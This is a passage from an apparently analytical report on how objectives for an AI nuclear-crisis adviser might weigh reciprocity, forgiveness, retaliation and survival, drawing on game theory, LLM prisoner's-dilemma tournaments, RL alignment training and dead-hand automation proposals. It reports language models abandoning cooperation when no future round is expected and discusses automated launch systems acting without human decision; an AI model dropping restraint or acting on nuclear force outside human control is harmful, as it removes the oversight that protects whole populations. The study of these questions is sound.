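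Giving returned restraint and returned harm separate weights changes the program's advice. With survival still weighted at 3 and returned restraint at 5, but returned harm reduced to 1, waiting scores 28, dispersal 25 and striking 12 if the missiles are real. If they are a radar fault, the totals don't change, and waiting is still far ahead. Waiting therefore ranks first however likely the attack is. With a single reciprocity weight of 5, the program recommended a strike once the likelihood of an attack passed about 84 percent.

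The lower weight on returned harm could weaken deterrence if an adversary learned of it. But even in ordinary life, the evidence on whether returning harm discourages further harm is mixed, according to Benard, Berg and Mize in *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?*. They suggest that the effect depends partly on how far people can build up their power to coerce. A designer therefore can't assume that a larger weight would increase deterrence.

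### What counts as "in kind"

If the other side jams an early-warning satellite, a reciprocal reply could match the type of act (jamming one of theirs), the damage, the danger or the intention. Jamming injures nobody, but if the satellite was the second sensor that would have exposed a false alarm, jamming it may be the most dangerous thing the other side could do short of firing.

An escalation ladder puts different kinds of acts on one scale. The strategist Herman Kahn's 1965 version had 44 rungs, and the simulated crises in *AI Arms and Influence* used 30 options adapted from it. Designers still have to decide which rung satellite jamming belongs on, and the other government may put it on a different one. They also have to choose the point from which to start counting each side's acts. If one country disperses its bombers in response to a military exercise that the other considers routine,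 each will believe that it is the one reciprocating.

### Tit-for-tat and the cost of a mistake

Most of the theory of reciprocity comes from a much simpler setting, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a crisis, cooperating would mean holding back and defecting would mean taking a hostile step. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), yet two defectors each score less than two cooperators.

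When the game is repeated, each player can respond to the other's earlier moves. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a tournament for computer programs that played this game. The winner was tit-for-tat, the simplest of the 14 entries, submitted by Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won again in a second tournament with 63 programs. Axelrod credited its success to five properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, it isn't aimed at outscoring its partner, and it is easy to understand.

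Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original Fortran code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the runs. They also found that the field suited it unusually well, because the entrants knew the result of the first tournament and many had written programs to cooperate with it. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* points out that tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a match. It wins by building a high total score across many partners, whereas a nuclear state usually faces the same one or two.

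Errors are a bigger problem. Suppose two tit-for-tat programs are cooperating and one defects by mistake. The other copies the defection in the next round, while the first copies the cooperation it has just received. They then trade places every round, one scoring 5 and the other 0. Only another mistake can end the alternation, and it is equally likely to restore cooperation or to lock both programs into defection. A mistake during mutual defection starts the alternation again. Over a very long game the pair spends half its time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter in mutual defection, so the average score is

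½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

Errors lower the long-run average from 3 to 2.25, the same as for two programs that tossed coins. Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise this average, but it does delay the first mistake. If each program errs once in 100 moves, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds, and a crisis of ten exchanges has an 18 percent chance of containing one.

When Knight and colleagues gave every program in the old tournament a 1 percent chance of making the wrong move, average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent and tit-for-tat lost first place. They note that this test is a little unfair, since many entrants would have added error correction if they had expected errors. Otto Borufsen's entry, which already had it, finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. It behaves much like tit-for-tat but detects endless alternation and breaks out of it.

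### Forgiving and apologising

Generous tit-for-tat ignores some defections. How many it can afford to ignore depends on what a cheat would gain. Let q be the chance that it forgives. A player who defects once against a cooperator gains 5 − 3 = 2 points in that round. If he then returns to cooperating, he meets retaliation with probability 1 − q and scores 0 instead of 3. Cheating once doesn't pay as long as

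2 ≤ 3 × (1 − q), which means q ≤ 1/3.

A player who defects in every round gets 5 when forgiven and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4q on average. That beats the 3 points from cooperating only when q is above 1/2, so one third is the limit that matters. The mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund gave the general formula in 1992, which Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, reproduces:

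q = the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P),

where T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. At this rate, an accidental defection between two generous players leads to two retaliations on average before somebody lets one pass. At a forgiveness rate of 10 percent, it leads to nine.

Nowak and Sigmund also let 100 strategies compete over many generations, with the higher scorers becoming more common. Near-constant defectors spread first by exploiting the trusting strategies. When few of those were left to exploit, a strategy close to tit-for-tat overtook the defectors, and a more generous one then replaced it. Strictness was needed to start cooperation but did badly once cooperation was common. In experiments with people, reported in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*,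 Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar likewise found that errors damage cooperation with a strictly reciprocal partner and that some generosity offsets the damage.

Players in a crisis usually move in turn, which models with simultaneous rounds don't capture. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied alternating moves with errors. Their populations settled into one of three states: constant defection, permanent retaliation after a single offence, or a cooperative mixture in which a rule called Forgiver was the most common. Forgiver answers a defection once and then tries cooperation again, even if the other player has defected a second time. The rule has no random element, so a nuclear adviser that followed it would be easier to defend than one that decided at random whether to recommend mercy. But two of the three outcomes were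 hostile, and a forgiving rule doesn't guarantee that the other side will cooperate.

Under contrite tit-for-tat, a program that defects by accident accepts one retaliation without answering it, and both sides then go back to cooperating. According to Wu and Axelrod (1995), generous tit-for-tat is highly effective against players that haven't adapted to errors, while the contrite version suits a field that has. The errors they study are failures to carry out a choice. Contrition would help after an accidental launch, because the country that launched would know it was at fault and could hold back when the other retaliated. It would not help after a radar fault, because a country hit in retaliation for missiles that never existed would believe it had done nothing wrong and see no reason to hold back.

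### A fraction of what each side sees

A government can also forgive by degrees, replying to every hostile act but a little less severely than it thinks the act deserved. The following arithmetic is this report's own and comes from no experiment. Two countries take turns. Each sees the other's last move as one rung higher on the escalation ladder than it really was, and answers with a fraction r of what it sees:

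next rung = r × (last rung + 1).

The exchange settles at rung r / (1 − r), where each reply matches the move before it. If r is 0.8, that is rung 4. If r is 1, each reply is one rung higher than the move before it, so the exchange never settles. The table starts from a move at rung 2.

| Fraction r | After 1 reply | After 5 replies | After 10 replies | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | rung 1 |
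| 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.8 | rung 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 6.6 | rung 9 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 12.0 | never |

Under exact reciprocity, the exchange keeps escalating instead of settling, even though the rule sounds fair and moderate. On Kahn's ladder, it would reach the top after 42 replies without either side ever intending to escalate. The results in the table are also very sensitive to r near 1. Raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 more than doubles the rung at which the exchange settles, and no analyst could measure a government's habits that finely during a crisis.

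A designer controls only one of the two fractions. If the two sides use different fractions, the exchange settles only when the product of the fractions is below 1. One country can answer in full if the other answers with 0.6, and they then settle at rungs 4 and 3. If the adversary answers with 1.3 times what it sees, the adviser's fraction has to stay below about 0.77. An error that grows with the size of the act is worse than a fixed one. If each side sees every act as 25 percent more severe than it was, replies at 0.8 only hold the level steady, so a crisis that has reached rung 20 stays there.

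The example leaves out deterrence, because each side only reacts and never considers what it could get away with. An adversary might read a half-strength reply as permission to go further. The rungs of the escalation ladder also aren't evenly spaced, and a side can't go partway from conventional to nuclear weapons.

### Why the error leans one way

The errors in the tournaments are random and are as likely to turn cooperation into defection as the reverse. The one-rung overestimate, however, always makes the other side look more hostile, and there is good reason to expect this kind of error in a crisis. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1976 that leaders' biases systematically distort how they read an adversary's intentions. *AI Arms and Influence* summarises him as arguing that these biases often produce spirals of hostility from harmless beginnings. A related idea is the security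 dilemma, in which what one state does to make itself safer can make another less safe. Dispersing the bombers is an example, because the other side can't see the motive.

Designers could build the same one-rung overestimate into a program by putting their own country's dispersal on rung 2, as a precaution, and the adversary's on rung 3, as a preparation for attack. An inspector could test for this bias by giving the program the same crisis twice, with the countries' names swapped the second time, and checking whether the assigned rungs change. A change is sometimes justified, because the same aircraft can have different roles in different war plans, but the designers should be able to explain it.

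### Osgood's proposal

Reciprocity keeps an exchange as it is, whether friendly or hostile, and cannot start an improvement. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to start one, called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side makes a small conciliatory move that leaves its ability to retaliate intact. It announces the move beforehand as part of a deliberate policy to reduce tension and invites the other side to respond in a form of its choosing. It keeps making such moves for a considerable time, even if the other side doesn't respond at first or tensions rise elsewhere. If the other side responds, the next moves can be larger.

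If both sides answer in full and both overestimate by one rung on the ladder, the level rises two rungs each cycle. A country that shows restraint alone must reply two rungs below an equal response every time to keep the level constant, because it has to offset the adversary's error as well as its own. Announcing a concession in advance may matter more than the concession itself if the announcement reduces the adversary's error.

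Supporters of GRIT point to two episodes. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did too. Moscow answered with gestures of its own, and a treaty banning most tests followed within two months. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew most American short-range nuclear weapons from overseas without waiting for a treaty, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. The other side did return restraint in both cases, but neither case shows how much the method contributed. In 1963 both leaders had just been through the Cuban crisis and had other reasons to reduce tensions, and in 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing.

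Laboratory results are inconclusive. In one experiment, an opponent retaliated against people who had penalised it, then sent them honest promises of cooperation. People who received a penalty equal to the one they had imposed cooperated more at first than people who received either of two other sizes, but the difference faded, presumably because the opponent never punished anyone who exploited its promises. An opponent that never retaliated did not do significantly worse. GRIT also takes months, so it suits a program that advises on arms control better than one that has fifteen minutes before impact. At most, an adviser in the missile crisis could borrow GRIT's practice of announcing moves, by telling the other government that the bombers are moving and why.

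### When there may be no next round

Axelrod (2000) traces cooperation between self-interested players to the shadow of the future. They hold back now because they expect to meet again and don't know which round will be the last. The payoffs determine how high w, the chance of another round, must be. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection no longer beats cooperation once w reaches 1/2, and alternating between defection and cooperation no longer does once w reaches 2/3. Tit-for-tat therefore can't keep a self-interested opponent cooperating if each round has more than a one-in-three chance of being the last.

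The generous player must also forgive less when the game might end before any retaliation. The limit becomes q ≤ 1 − 2/(3w), where w is the chance of another round. At a 90 percent chance, the player can forgive at most 26 percent of defections instead of 33, and at two-thirds it can't forgive any. So the rule that works best against mistakes can forgive the least when both sides think the end is near, which is also when a mistake would do the most harm.

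The analogy fails for nuclear war in a more basic way. In a game of 200 rounds, a player who suffers one undeserved defection loses 3 points out of about 600 and can earn them back, but a destroyed country can't be recovered. The chance of another round is also fixed in the tournaments, whereas in a nuclear crisis each player's move changes it. That might make both sides more careful, or it might persuade one of them that a disarming strike would end the game in its favour. The theory of repeated reciprocity fits the lower levels of escalation reasonably well, such as jammed satellites, alerts and phone calls, because both governments still expect to survive. It gives almost no support to a large weight on returning a nuclear strike, because after an all-out exchange there is no later round in which the other side could act on the lesson.

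### How language models play the game

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had language models play this game and varied the chance of a next round. They ran seven tournaments in which models played against ten classic strategies or against one another. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions and wrote a reason for each. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave every model the payoffs, the match history, and the chance that the game would end after each round, and told it to maximise its total score. The table covers Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. "Forgives" means that the model cooperated straight after the other player betrayed it.

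| Tournament | Gemini cooperates | GPT cooperates | Gemini forgives | GPT forgives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending | 85% | 88% | 3% | 16% |
| 25% chance of ending | 77% | 87% | 2% | 19% |
| 75% chance of ending | 2% | 96% | 0% | 17% |
| 10%, random player re-added each phase | 84% | 87% | 11% | 23% |
| 10%, three language models | 93% | 96% | 9% | 47% |

When the game had a 75 percent chance of ending, far above the one-in-three limit, Gemini almost stopped cooperating, much as a self-interested player should in theory. High scorers multiplied between phases, and Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16 while GPT-4o mini disappeared. The difference in scores behind this change was small, at 2.21 points per move against 2.17. Both models forgave more when a random player kept returning, which looks like a sensible adjustment to a noisier field.

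In the three-model tournament, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku forgave 63 percent of betrayals, well above the one-third limit, yet its number of players rose from 4 to 5. GPT-4o mini forgave less, and its number fell from 4 to 3. Exceeding the limit evidently doesn't ruin a player whose partners mostly cooperate.

Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest choosing Gemini to act for you in uncertain times. For a nuclear adviser, however, Gemini's record is more worrying than GPT's. A model that drops all restraint when it expects no next round would do so just when a frightened leader believes the final exchange has begun. But the results are weak evidence about any current system, because the models are small and old by now, each tournament ran once, and GPT's 17 percent in the shortest games seems to be based on six decisions.

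A model that reciprocates in one game may not do so in another. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, a 2025 paper, compared models in two social dilemmas. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, DeepSeek-R1 matched an opponent that always defected, but in the prisoner's dilemma it defected whatever the opponent did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet adapted to constant defectors in both games.

### Training a model not to betray

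Designers can try to train the rule into a model instead of relying on the model to have learned it already. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with reinforcement learning on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Over 1,000 training episodes, a moral reward subtracted 3 points whenever the model defected against a player who had cooperated. This penalty encourages the model to return restraint but gives it no reason to punish a defector.

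In their game, defecting against a cooperator scored 4 points instead of 5. When designers add the penalty to the game's payoffs, this defection scores 4 − 3 = 1, compared with 3 for cooperating, so the model should cooperate. The penalty doesn't apply against a defector, so defecting still scores 1 instead of 0. The combined reward therefore favours something close to tit-for-tat, even without a bonus for retaliation.

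Whether a penalty deters betrayal depends on how much betrayal pays. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), a follow-up, defines the reward as the game payoff plus 0.5 times the moral judgement, so a penalty of 3 lowers the reward by 1.5. In a game that pays 4 for betrayal, betraying would then be worth 2.5, less than the 3 points for cooperating. In a game that pays 5, it would be worth 3.5, more than cooperating. A model trained against the smaller temptation would have had no incentive to resist the larger one, and a chance to disarm an enemy could be a very large temptation.

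*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* describes a different approach, tested in a 2025 experiment. It defines one utility function for a selfish agent and another for a morally motivated agent, computes each agent's best choice in a version of the dilemma where one player moves first, and trains GPT-4o to imitate those choices. Anyone can read and dispute the functions before training starts, but the model learns only from examples of the resulting choices.

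Tennant and colleagues found that the trained norm carried over to four other games with the same two-by-two layout of choices and payoffs. But the model behaved differently when the labels of the two actions were swapped, so it had apparently learned something about the labels as well as the norm. In all of these games, the model was also told whether the other player had cooperated. A program advising on a radar warning of four missiles would have to estimate that, and the penalty for striking a country that had held back would be weighted by the estimated probability that it had. After an alarm that put the chance of attack at 91 percent, a penalty of 3 would count as 0.27, which is 9 percent of 3, even if the alarm was false.

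## Building retaliation into a machine

A program trained only to return restraint has no reason to punish an attack, and counting lives on both sides weighs against retaliation. Suppose a real nuclear attack has devastated the country and the leader can still order a reply. If the devastation of each country counts as 1, the total damage is 1 without retaliation and 2 with it. Retaliation saves nobody at this stage, so a program that counts lives on both sides recommends holding back. An enemy who knows this has less to fear from attacking.

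Before an attack, the same scale favors threatening to retaliate, even though it favors holding back once an attack has happened. Suppose the chance of attack is 5 percent if the country makes no threat, which gives an expected loss of 0.05. If the enemy believes that retaliation will certainly follow, the chance falls to 1 percent. Every attack now leads to an exchange, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. As with the threshold for a first strike, a heavier survival weight changes neither result. The program's choice depends on whether it scores whole policies in advance or single acts when the time comes.

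### Commitment and chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window should win, provided the other driver sees it in time and hasn't done the same.

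Schelling also described a weaker threat, one that "leaves something to chance". A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still take a step, such as a high alert, that makes one more likely. Suppose the enemy wants territory worth 0.04 to it and would lose 1 in a nuclear exchange. A 5 percent risk of an exchange gives it an expected loss of 0.05, which is enough to deter it. The threatening side would lose 2 in an exchange, but its expected loss at this risk is only 0.1, so the threat is easier to believe. This argument suits the lower levels of escalation. It offers little support for threats to retaliate after an all-out attack, when there is nothing left to bargain over. The risk also has to be real, so it adds up from one crisis to the next.

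In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn imagined an extreme form of commitment, a buried "doomsday machine" that would kill everyone on Earth if its sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Nobody could doubt the threat, but Kahn rejected the machine because nobody could control it and a failure would kill too many people. If killing everyone counts as a loss of 50 on the scale above, even a machine that never misfired would be worth building only if it cut the chance of attack from 5 percent to below 0.1 percent.

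A reciprocity term can work as a smaller commitment. Give the program a credit, c, for answering a real attack. Retaliation then costs 2 − c and holding back costs 1, so any credit above 1 makes the program recommend retaliation once an attack is certain. If the attack is uncertain, a launch on a false alarm earns no credit and starts an exchange that costs 2. With P as the probability that the attack is real, retaliation ranks first when

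P > 2 / (1 + c).

A credit of 1.1 requires about 95 percent confidence, while a credit of 3 requires only 50 percent. Raising the credit to make the threat more convincing would therefore make the program launch on weaker evidence. The credit can stay small if the program waits for nuclear explosions on its own country's territory, because an attack is then almost certain to have happened.

### The paradoxes of deterrence

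The philosopher Gregory Kavka set out the moral side of the problem in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). He considered a nation that can probably prevent a terrible attack only by intending to retaliate against innocent people, although retaliating after the attack would be wrong. If the intention greatly reduces the expected harm, it seems right to form it. But a rational and good leader can't form it, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. She would then have reason to corrupt herself so that she could form it.

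A government might avoid having to change its leader's character by building the disposition to retaliate into software. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) base their theory of automated threats on this idea in *Delegating Destruction*. They point out that a computer takes no account of the harm a nuclear war would do unless someone programs it to. Adding a survival term that covers both sides would make an automated launch system count that harm, and so remove the feature that made its threat believable. Automation also leaves the moral problem in place, because the people who switch the machine on know what it may do. They can justify switching it on only by the estimated chances of attack and accident.

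David Gauthier denied that there was a paradox. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), he argued that if adopting a policy of retaliation is rational given the chance of having to carry it out, then carrying it out is rational too. On the figures above, the policy reduces the loss from 0.05 to 0.02, and a government can't get that reduction while planning to hold back. The argument is persuasive if the enemy can see the plan, and an inspector might be able to read a program's plan more easily than a person's. But a government is unlikely to show an enemy its launch code, and it could change the code after showing it.

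Gauthier's argument is weakest after an attack. The program must choose a loss of 2 over a loss of 1 for a benefit that has already failed to arrive. The attack is also evidence that the original estimate of 1 percent was too low. Gauthier largely gave up the view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), where he held that an agent should stick to a plan only while it can still expect to do better than if it had never adopted the plan. A country about to turn an unanswered attack into an exchange can't expect that.

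David Lewis replied to both in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984). He saw no contradiction in calling it rational to form an intention and irrational to act on it, because the two judgments are about different things. He also thought such a bargain is seldom necessary in the real world. The weapons themselves deter, since an attacker can never be sure that the victim won't use them. If conquest is worth a twentieth of what the attacker would lose in an exchange, even a 6 percent chance of retaliation makes the expected loss greater than the expected gain.

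Lewis's reply seems the best of the three for most purposes, and it removes much of the need for an automated threat. But it relies on doubt in the attacker's mind. A published objective that ranks holding back first after every attack could remove that doubt, if the attacker also expected the leader to follow the advice.

### What the Soviet Union built

In the 1970s, Soviet planners feared that a sudden strike could kill the country's leaders before they ordered retaliation. One solution is to give commanders advance authority to launch. Blair (2014), a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, writes that successive American presidents gave senior and mid-grade commanders this authority under certain conditions. Soviet political culture was too centralised to accept this. The Soviet Union instead dug deep command bunkers and built the Perimeter system, which Western writers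 call the Dead Hand.

Russian officials have confirmed a few facts about Perimeter. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) cites a statement on the Defence Ministry's website that the missile forces introduced it in 1986. Their commander said in 2011 that it was still on duty. Perimeter duplicates the ordinary command system, in which a launch needs codes from at least two of the three briefcases that the President, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff carry. If that system is gone, Perimeter fires command missiles that broadcast the launch order in flight to the surviving silos and submarines. Its other capabilities are officially unknown, and Ryabikhin treats reports that it runs on artificial intelligence as unconfirmed.

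The main dispute is whether the Soviet system needs a person to trigger a launch. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote in The New York Times that the system could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead. He linked it to a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) instead describes a semi-automated system. Once the equipment had detected signs of a nuclear explosion and lost contact with the military hierarchy, three officers in a bunker were to launch the command missiles.

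Former Soviet officials disagree about whether the military deployed an automatic trigger for nuclear retaliation. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) contains a Pentagon contractor's interviews with them. General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, said that Soviet designers explored a trigger that would respond to light, seismic shock, radiation or air density, but stopped work because they found it too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said that the military did deploy the trigger, to be activated only in a crisis. The command missiles are well documented, but the evidence for a fully automatic version consists of conflicting recollections.

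Moscow's secrecy about Perimeter is also hard to reconcile with deterrence, since a threat can't deter an enemy that hasn't heard of it. Perimeter may have been meant to influence Soviet leaders as much as American ones. A leader who trusts the system to retaliate after his death has less reason to launch on the first radar warning, and could wait to see whether any missiles land. In that role, an automated system might prevent an accidental war, because it was triggered by an explosion rather than a radar warning and because the leaders believed in it.

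### An American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, proposed an American counterpart. They argued that new weapons are shortening the time a president has to respond. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, land-based missiles about 30 minutes and submarine missiles about 15, while a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six minutes. They considered three other remedies: forces that could absorb a first strike, a policy of striking first on strategic warning, and weapons near the enemy's borders that would put it under the same time pressure. Under their proposed AI-based system, the president would choose responses ahead of time, and the software would detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces.

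The proposed system was meant to be more than a dead man's switch like Perimeter, because it would select the response using its own assessment of the incoming threat. That would make it more flexible but also more dependent on early warning, which produced the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

In War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, written five years later, Lowther and McGiffin described the design in more detail. In peacetime, a new president would review a range of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. During an attack, the system would select the chosen response that fitted best, then show it to the president in manual mode or carry it out in automatic mode. The president could switch from manual to automatic during a crisis and tell the enemy, in the hope of encouraging restraint. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree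 on each assessment, and a person would step in if they didn't.

The manual mode has much to recommend it, since a choice made calmly in advance might well be better than one made in six minutes. Presidents don't take part in the regular command exercises, according to Lowther and McGiffin, so they would face the decision for the first time in a real attack. But the agreement rule offers less protection than it seems to, because different algorithms that read the same faulty data can all make the same mistake, as three command centres did in 1979.

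Critics concentrated on the automatic mode. According to the Bulletin's report on the 2019 proposal, the risk of an accidental launch was a main objection for Tom Nichols, a professor at the US Naval War College. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, wrote that an American dead hand should "remain a dead issue". The argument from time pressure also has a gap. Lowther and McGiffin count the deaths of many Americans against absorbing a first strike, but a faster reply wouldn't stop missiles already in flight. Automation could save those people only by deterring the attack. Survivable submarines deter in much the same way without requiring a decision within six minutes, as long as someone with authority survives to give the order.

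US policy has gone against the proposal. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording seems to exclude the automatic mode, even if the president had personally chosen the responses, because software would match the attack to a response and execute it. Chris McGuire, who suggested such a commitment in 2021, recalls in ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found the idea odd and asked why anyone would use AI for nuclear decisions. Other governments may be more open to automation. Horowitz and colleagues expect it to appeal most to states that doubt their forces could survive a first strike, and perhaps to regimes that fear a coup and want only a few trusted people in control.

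### Automated threats in three surveys

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a threat more convincing. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, Russia's AI systems will launch automatically when Russian sensors detect a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the systems are on.

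The first study, in September 2023, randomly assigned one of the two versions to each of 800 British adults. The second, in February 2024, repeated the test on about 1,060 people but left out the sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. In October 2024 the polling firm YouGov showed both versions, in random order, to 117 British Members of Parliament. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the human-controlled one.

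| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Willingness to cross Putin's red line | Perceived chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | Lower, but not significantly | Higher |
| 117 MPs | 0.6 points higher, not significant | About 9 points lower | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

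In the first study, 20 percent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read about Putin's own threat. Even so, between 42 and 47 percent of the sample supported crossing it. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, automation did not increase support for military spending or for keeping British nuclear weapons.

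The MPs' answers are the hardest to interpret. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent under both threats, yet fewer of them would defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or that they thought an unprecedented machine would be an easier excuse to give voters for backing down. The survey results are consistent with both explanations. With only 117 MPs surveyed, the nine-point difference in defiance also amounts to only about ten people.

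*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the study, includes a third condition in which Putin only hints at nuclear use. Among the MPs, an explicit threat under Putin's control raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 3.6 points over the hint, and an automated threat raised it by 4.5. Most of the increase therefore came from making the threat explicit, and automation added only 0.9 points.

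These results don't show what a prime minister would do, because MPs don't order air strikes and survey respondents don't have to live with the result. The scenario also assumes proof that the machine is on, which is the hardest requirement for such a threat to meet. A real government would have to judge that from intelligence, and might suspect a bluff or a hidden override. As Schwartz and Horowitz point out in a later article, Perimeter was a defensive system, whereas this threat would protect an invasion. Because it isn't a threat to retaliate in kind, the results are weak evidence on whether automation helps to deter a nuclear attack, where a threat to retaliate is already fairly believable.

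### How much accident risk a threat can justify

The opening figures can show when an automated threat is worth its risks. Let a be the chance that the machine launches by accident. The other side would retaliate, so an accident costs 2. An automated threat beats having no threat when

0.02 + 2a < 0.05,

which means when a is below 1.5 percent.

But few nuclear powers have to choose between a machine and no threat at all. Suppose a threat under human control already brings the chance of attack down to 1.1 percent. Its expected cost is 0.011 × 2 = 0.022, and automation is better only when

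0.02 + 2a < 0.022.

The machine can now add at most 0.1 percent to the accident risk of the human system, one-fifteenth of the earlier limit. Counting only damage at home raises the earlier limit to 4 percent but leaves the new one at 0.1 percent. Comparing automation with having no threat therefore makes it look far better than it should, and anyone assessing a proposal to automate should ask what the existing forces already deter.

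The calculation assumes that a leader would always retaliate, so it may understate how well the human system does. If a leader who would hold back half the time deters the enemy just as well, the human system's expected loss is 0.011 × 1.5 = 0.0165. That is below the machine's 0.02, even if the machine never makes a mistake. On these figures, automation can have the lower expected loss only if the leader would retaliate more than about 82 percent of the time. A machine could also be programmed to hold back, but the bluff would work only if its code stayed secret.

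Meeting the 0.1 percent limit would be difficult. False alarms came about once every 50 days in 1979 and 1980, an unusually high rate. At that rate, a system left in automatic mode for a ten-day crisis would face a false alarm in about one crisis in five. To keep the chance of a mistaken launch below 1.5 percent per crisis, it could launch on no more than 1 false alarm in 13. To keep it below 0.1 percent, it could launch on no more than 1 in 200. If the enemy had a similar machine, one mistake would set off both, as an error does between two tit-for-tat programs, but there would be no later round to recover in.

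War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* argues that the option to fire missiles before incoming warheads land makes a launch more likely only when the alarm is false, because the United States would respond to a real attack anyway. The National Security Archive traces this option in American strategy to the late 1970s. The argument also applies to automated retaliation wherever leaders and communications would survive the first strike. It doesn't apply to a country whose whole command could die in the first minutes, since a machine might then be the only thing able to retaliate. Such a country has a real case for building something like Perimeter, but also a strong case for spending the money on survivable command posts first.

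### What an enemy can do with a known survival weight

An enemy doesn't need to attack in order to exploit a program that values survival. It can threaten to. Take the simple catastrophe term, in which total cost equals the ordinary cost plus W times the chance of war. If refusing a demand raises the chance of war by Δ, the program will recommend any concession that costs less than

W × Δ.

A weight that makes the program cautious about its own country's actions also makes it concede more to an enemy who raises the risk of war. Suppose ordinary losses run from 0 to 10 and the enemy can raise the chance of war by a tenth of a percentage point. With W at 100, the program would concede only 0.1. With W at 10,000, it would concede up to 10, the largest ordinary loss. Under lexical priority, any increase in the chance of war outranks every ordinary loss, so the enemy could get the same concession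 with an even smaller increase.

A very large weight would magnify differences that are too small to measure. The MPs' estimates for the two threats differed by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. At a weight of 10,000, that gap would justify a concession of 60, six times the largest ordinary loss. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the MPs' caution to Pascal's wager, the argument that a person should believe in God because the possible loss from disbelief is infinite. An enemy who knew the weight could create such uncertainty on purpose, for example by announcing an automated system that nobody could inspect.

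Scoring policies instead of single acts helps the program resist repeated demands, but it helps much more when the weight W is moderate than when it is enormous. Suppose W is 600 and refusing a demand raises the chance of war by 1 percentage point, an expected loss of 6. Judged alone, a demand that would mean a loss of 2 looks worth accepting. If accepting it would bring three more like it, the total loss is 8, and the program should refuse the first one, assuming that a single refusal would end the matter. With W at 10,000, the expected loss from refusal is 100, and the enemy could collect nearly 50 such concessions before the program recommended refusing.

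Governments could keep the weight secret, although a rival might infer it from how the country behaved in earlier crises or by testing a similar model. Secrecy would make a heavy survival weight harder to exploit, but it would also keep a promise to retaliate from deterring anyone. A designer could publish the limits on first use and leave retaliation out of the program's rankings, so that an enemy reading the code would learn nothing about how the leader would answer an attack. The leader would then have to decide how to respond without a recommendation, possibly in only a few minutes.

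## Testing changed objectives in simulated crises

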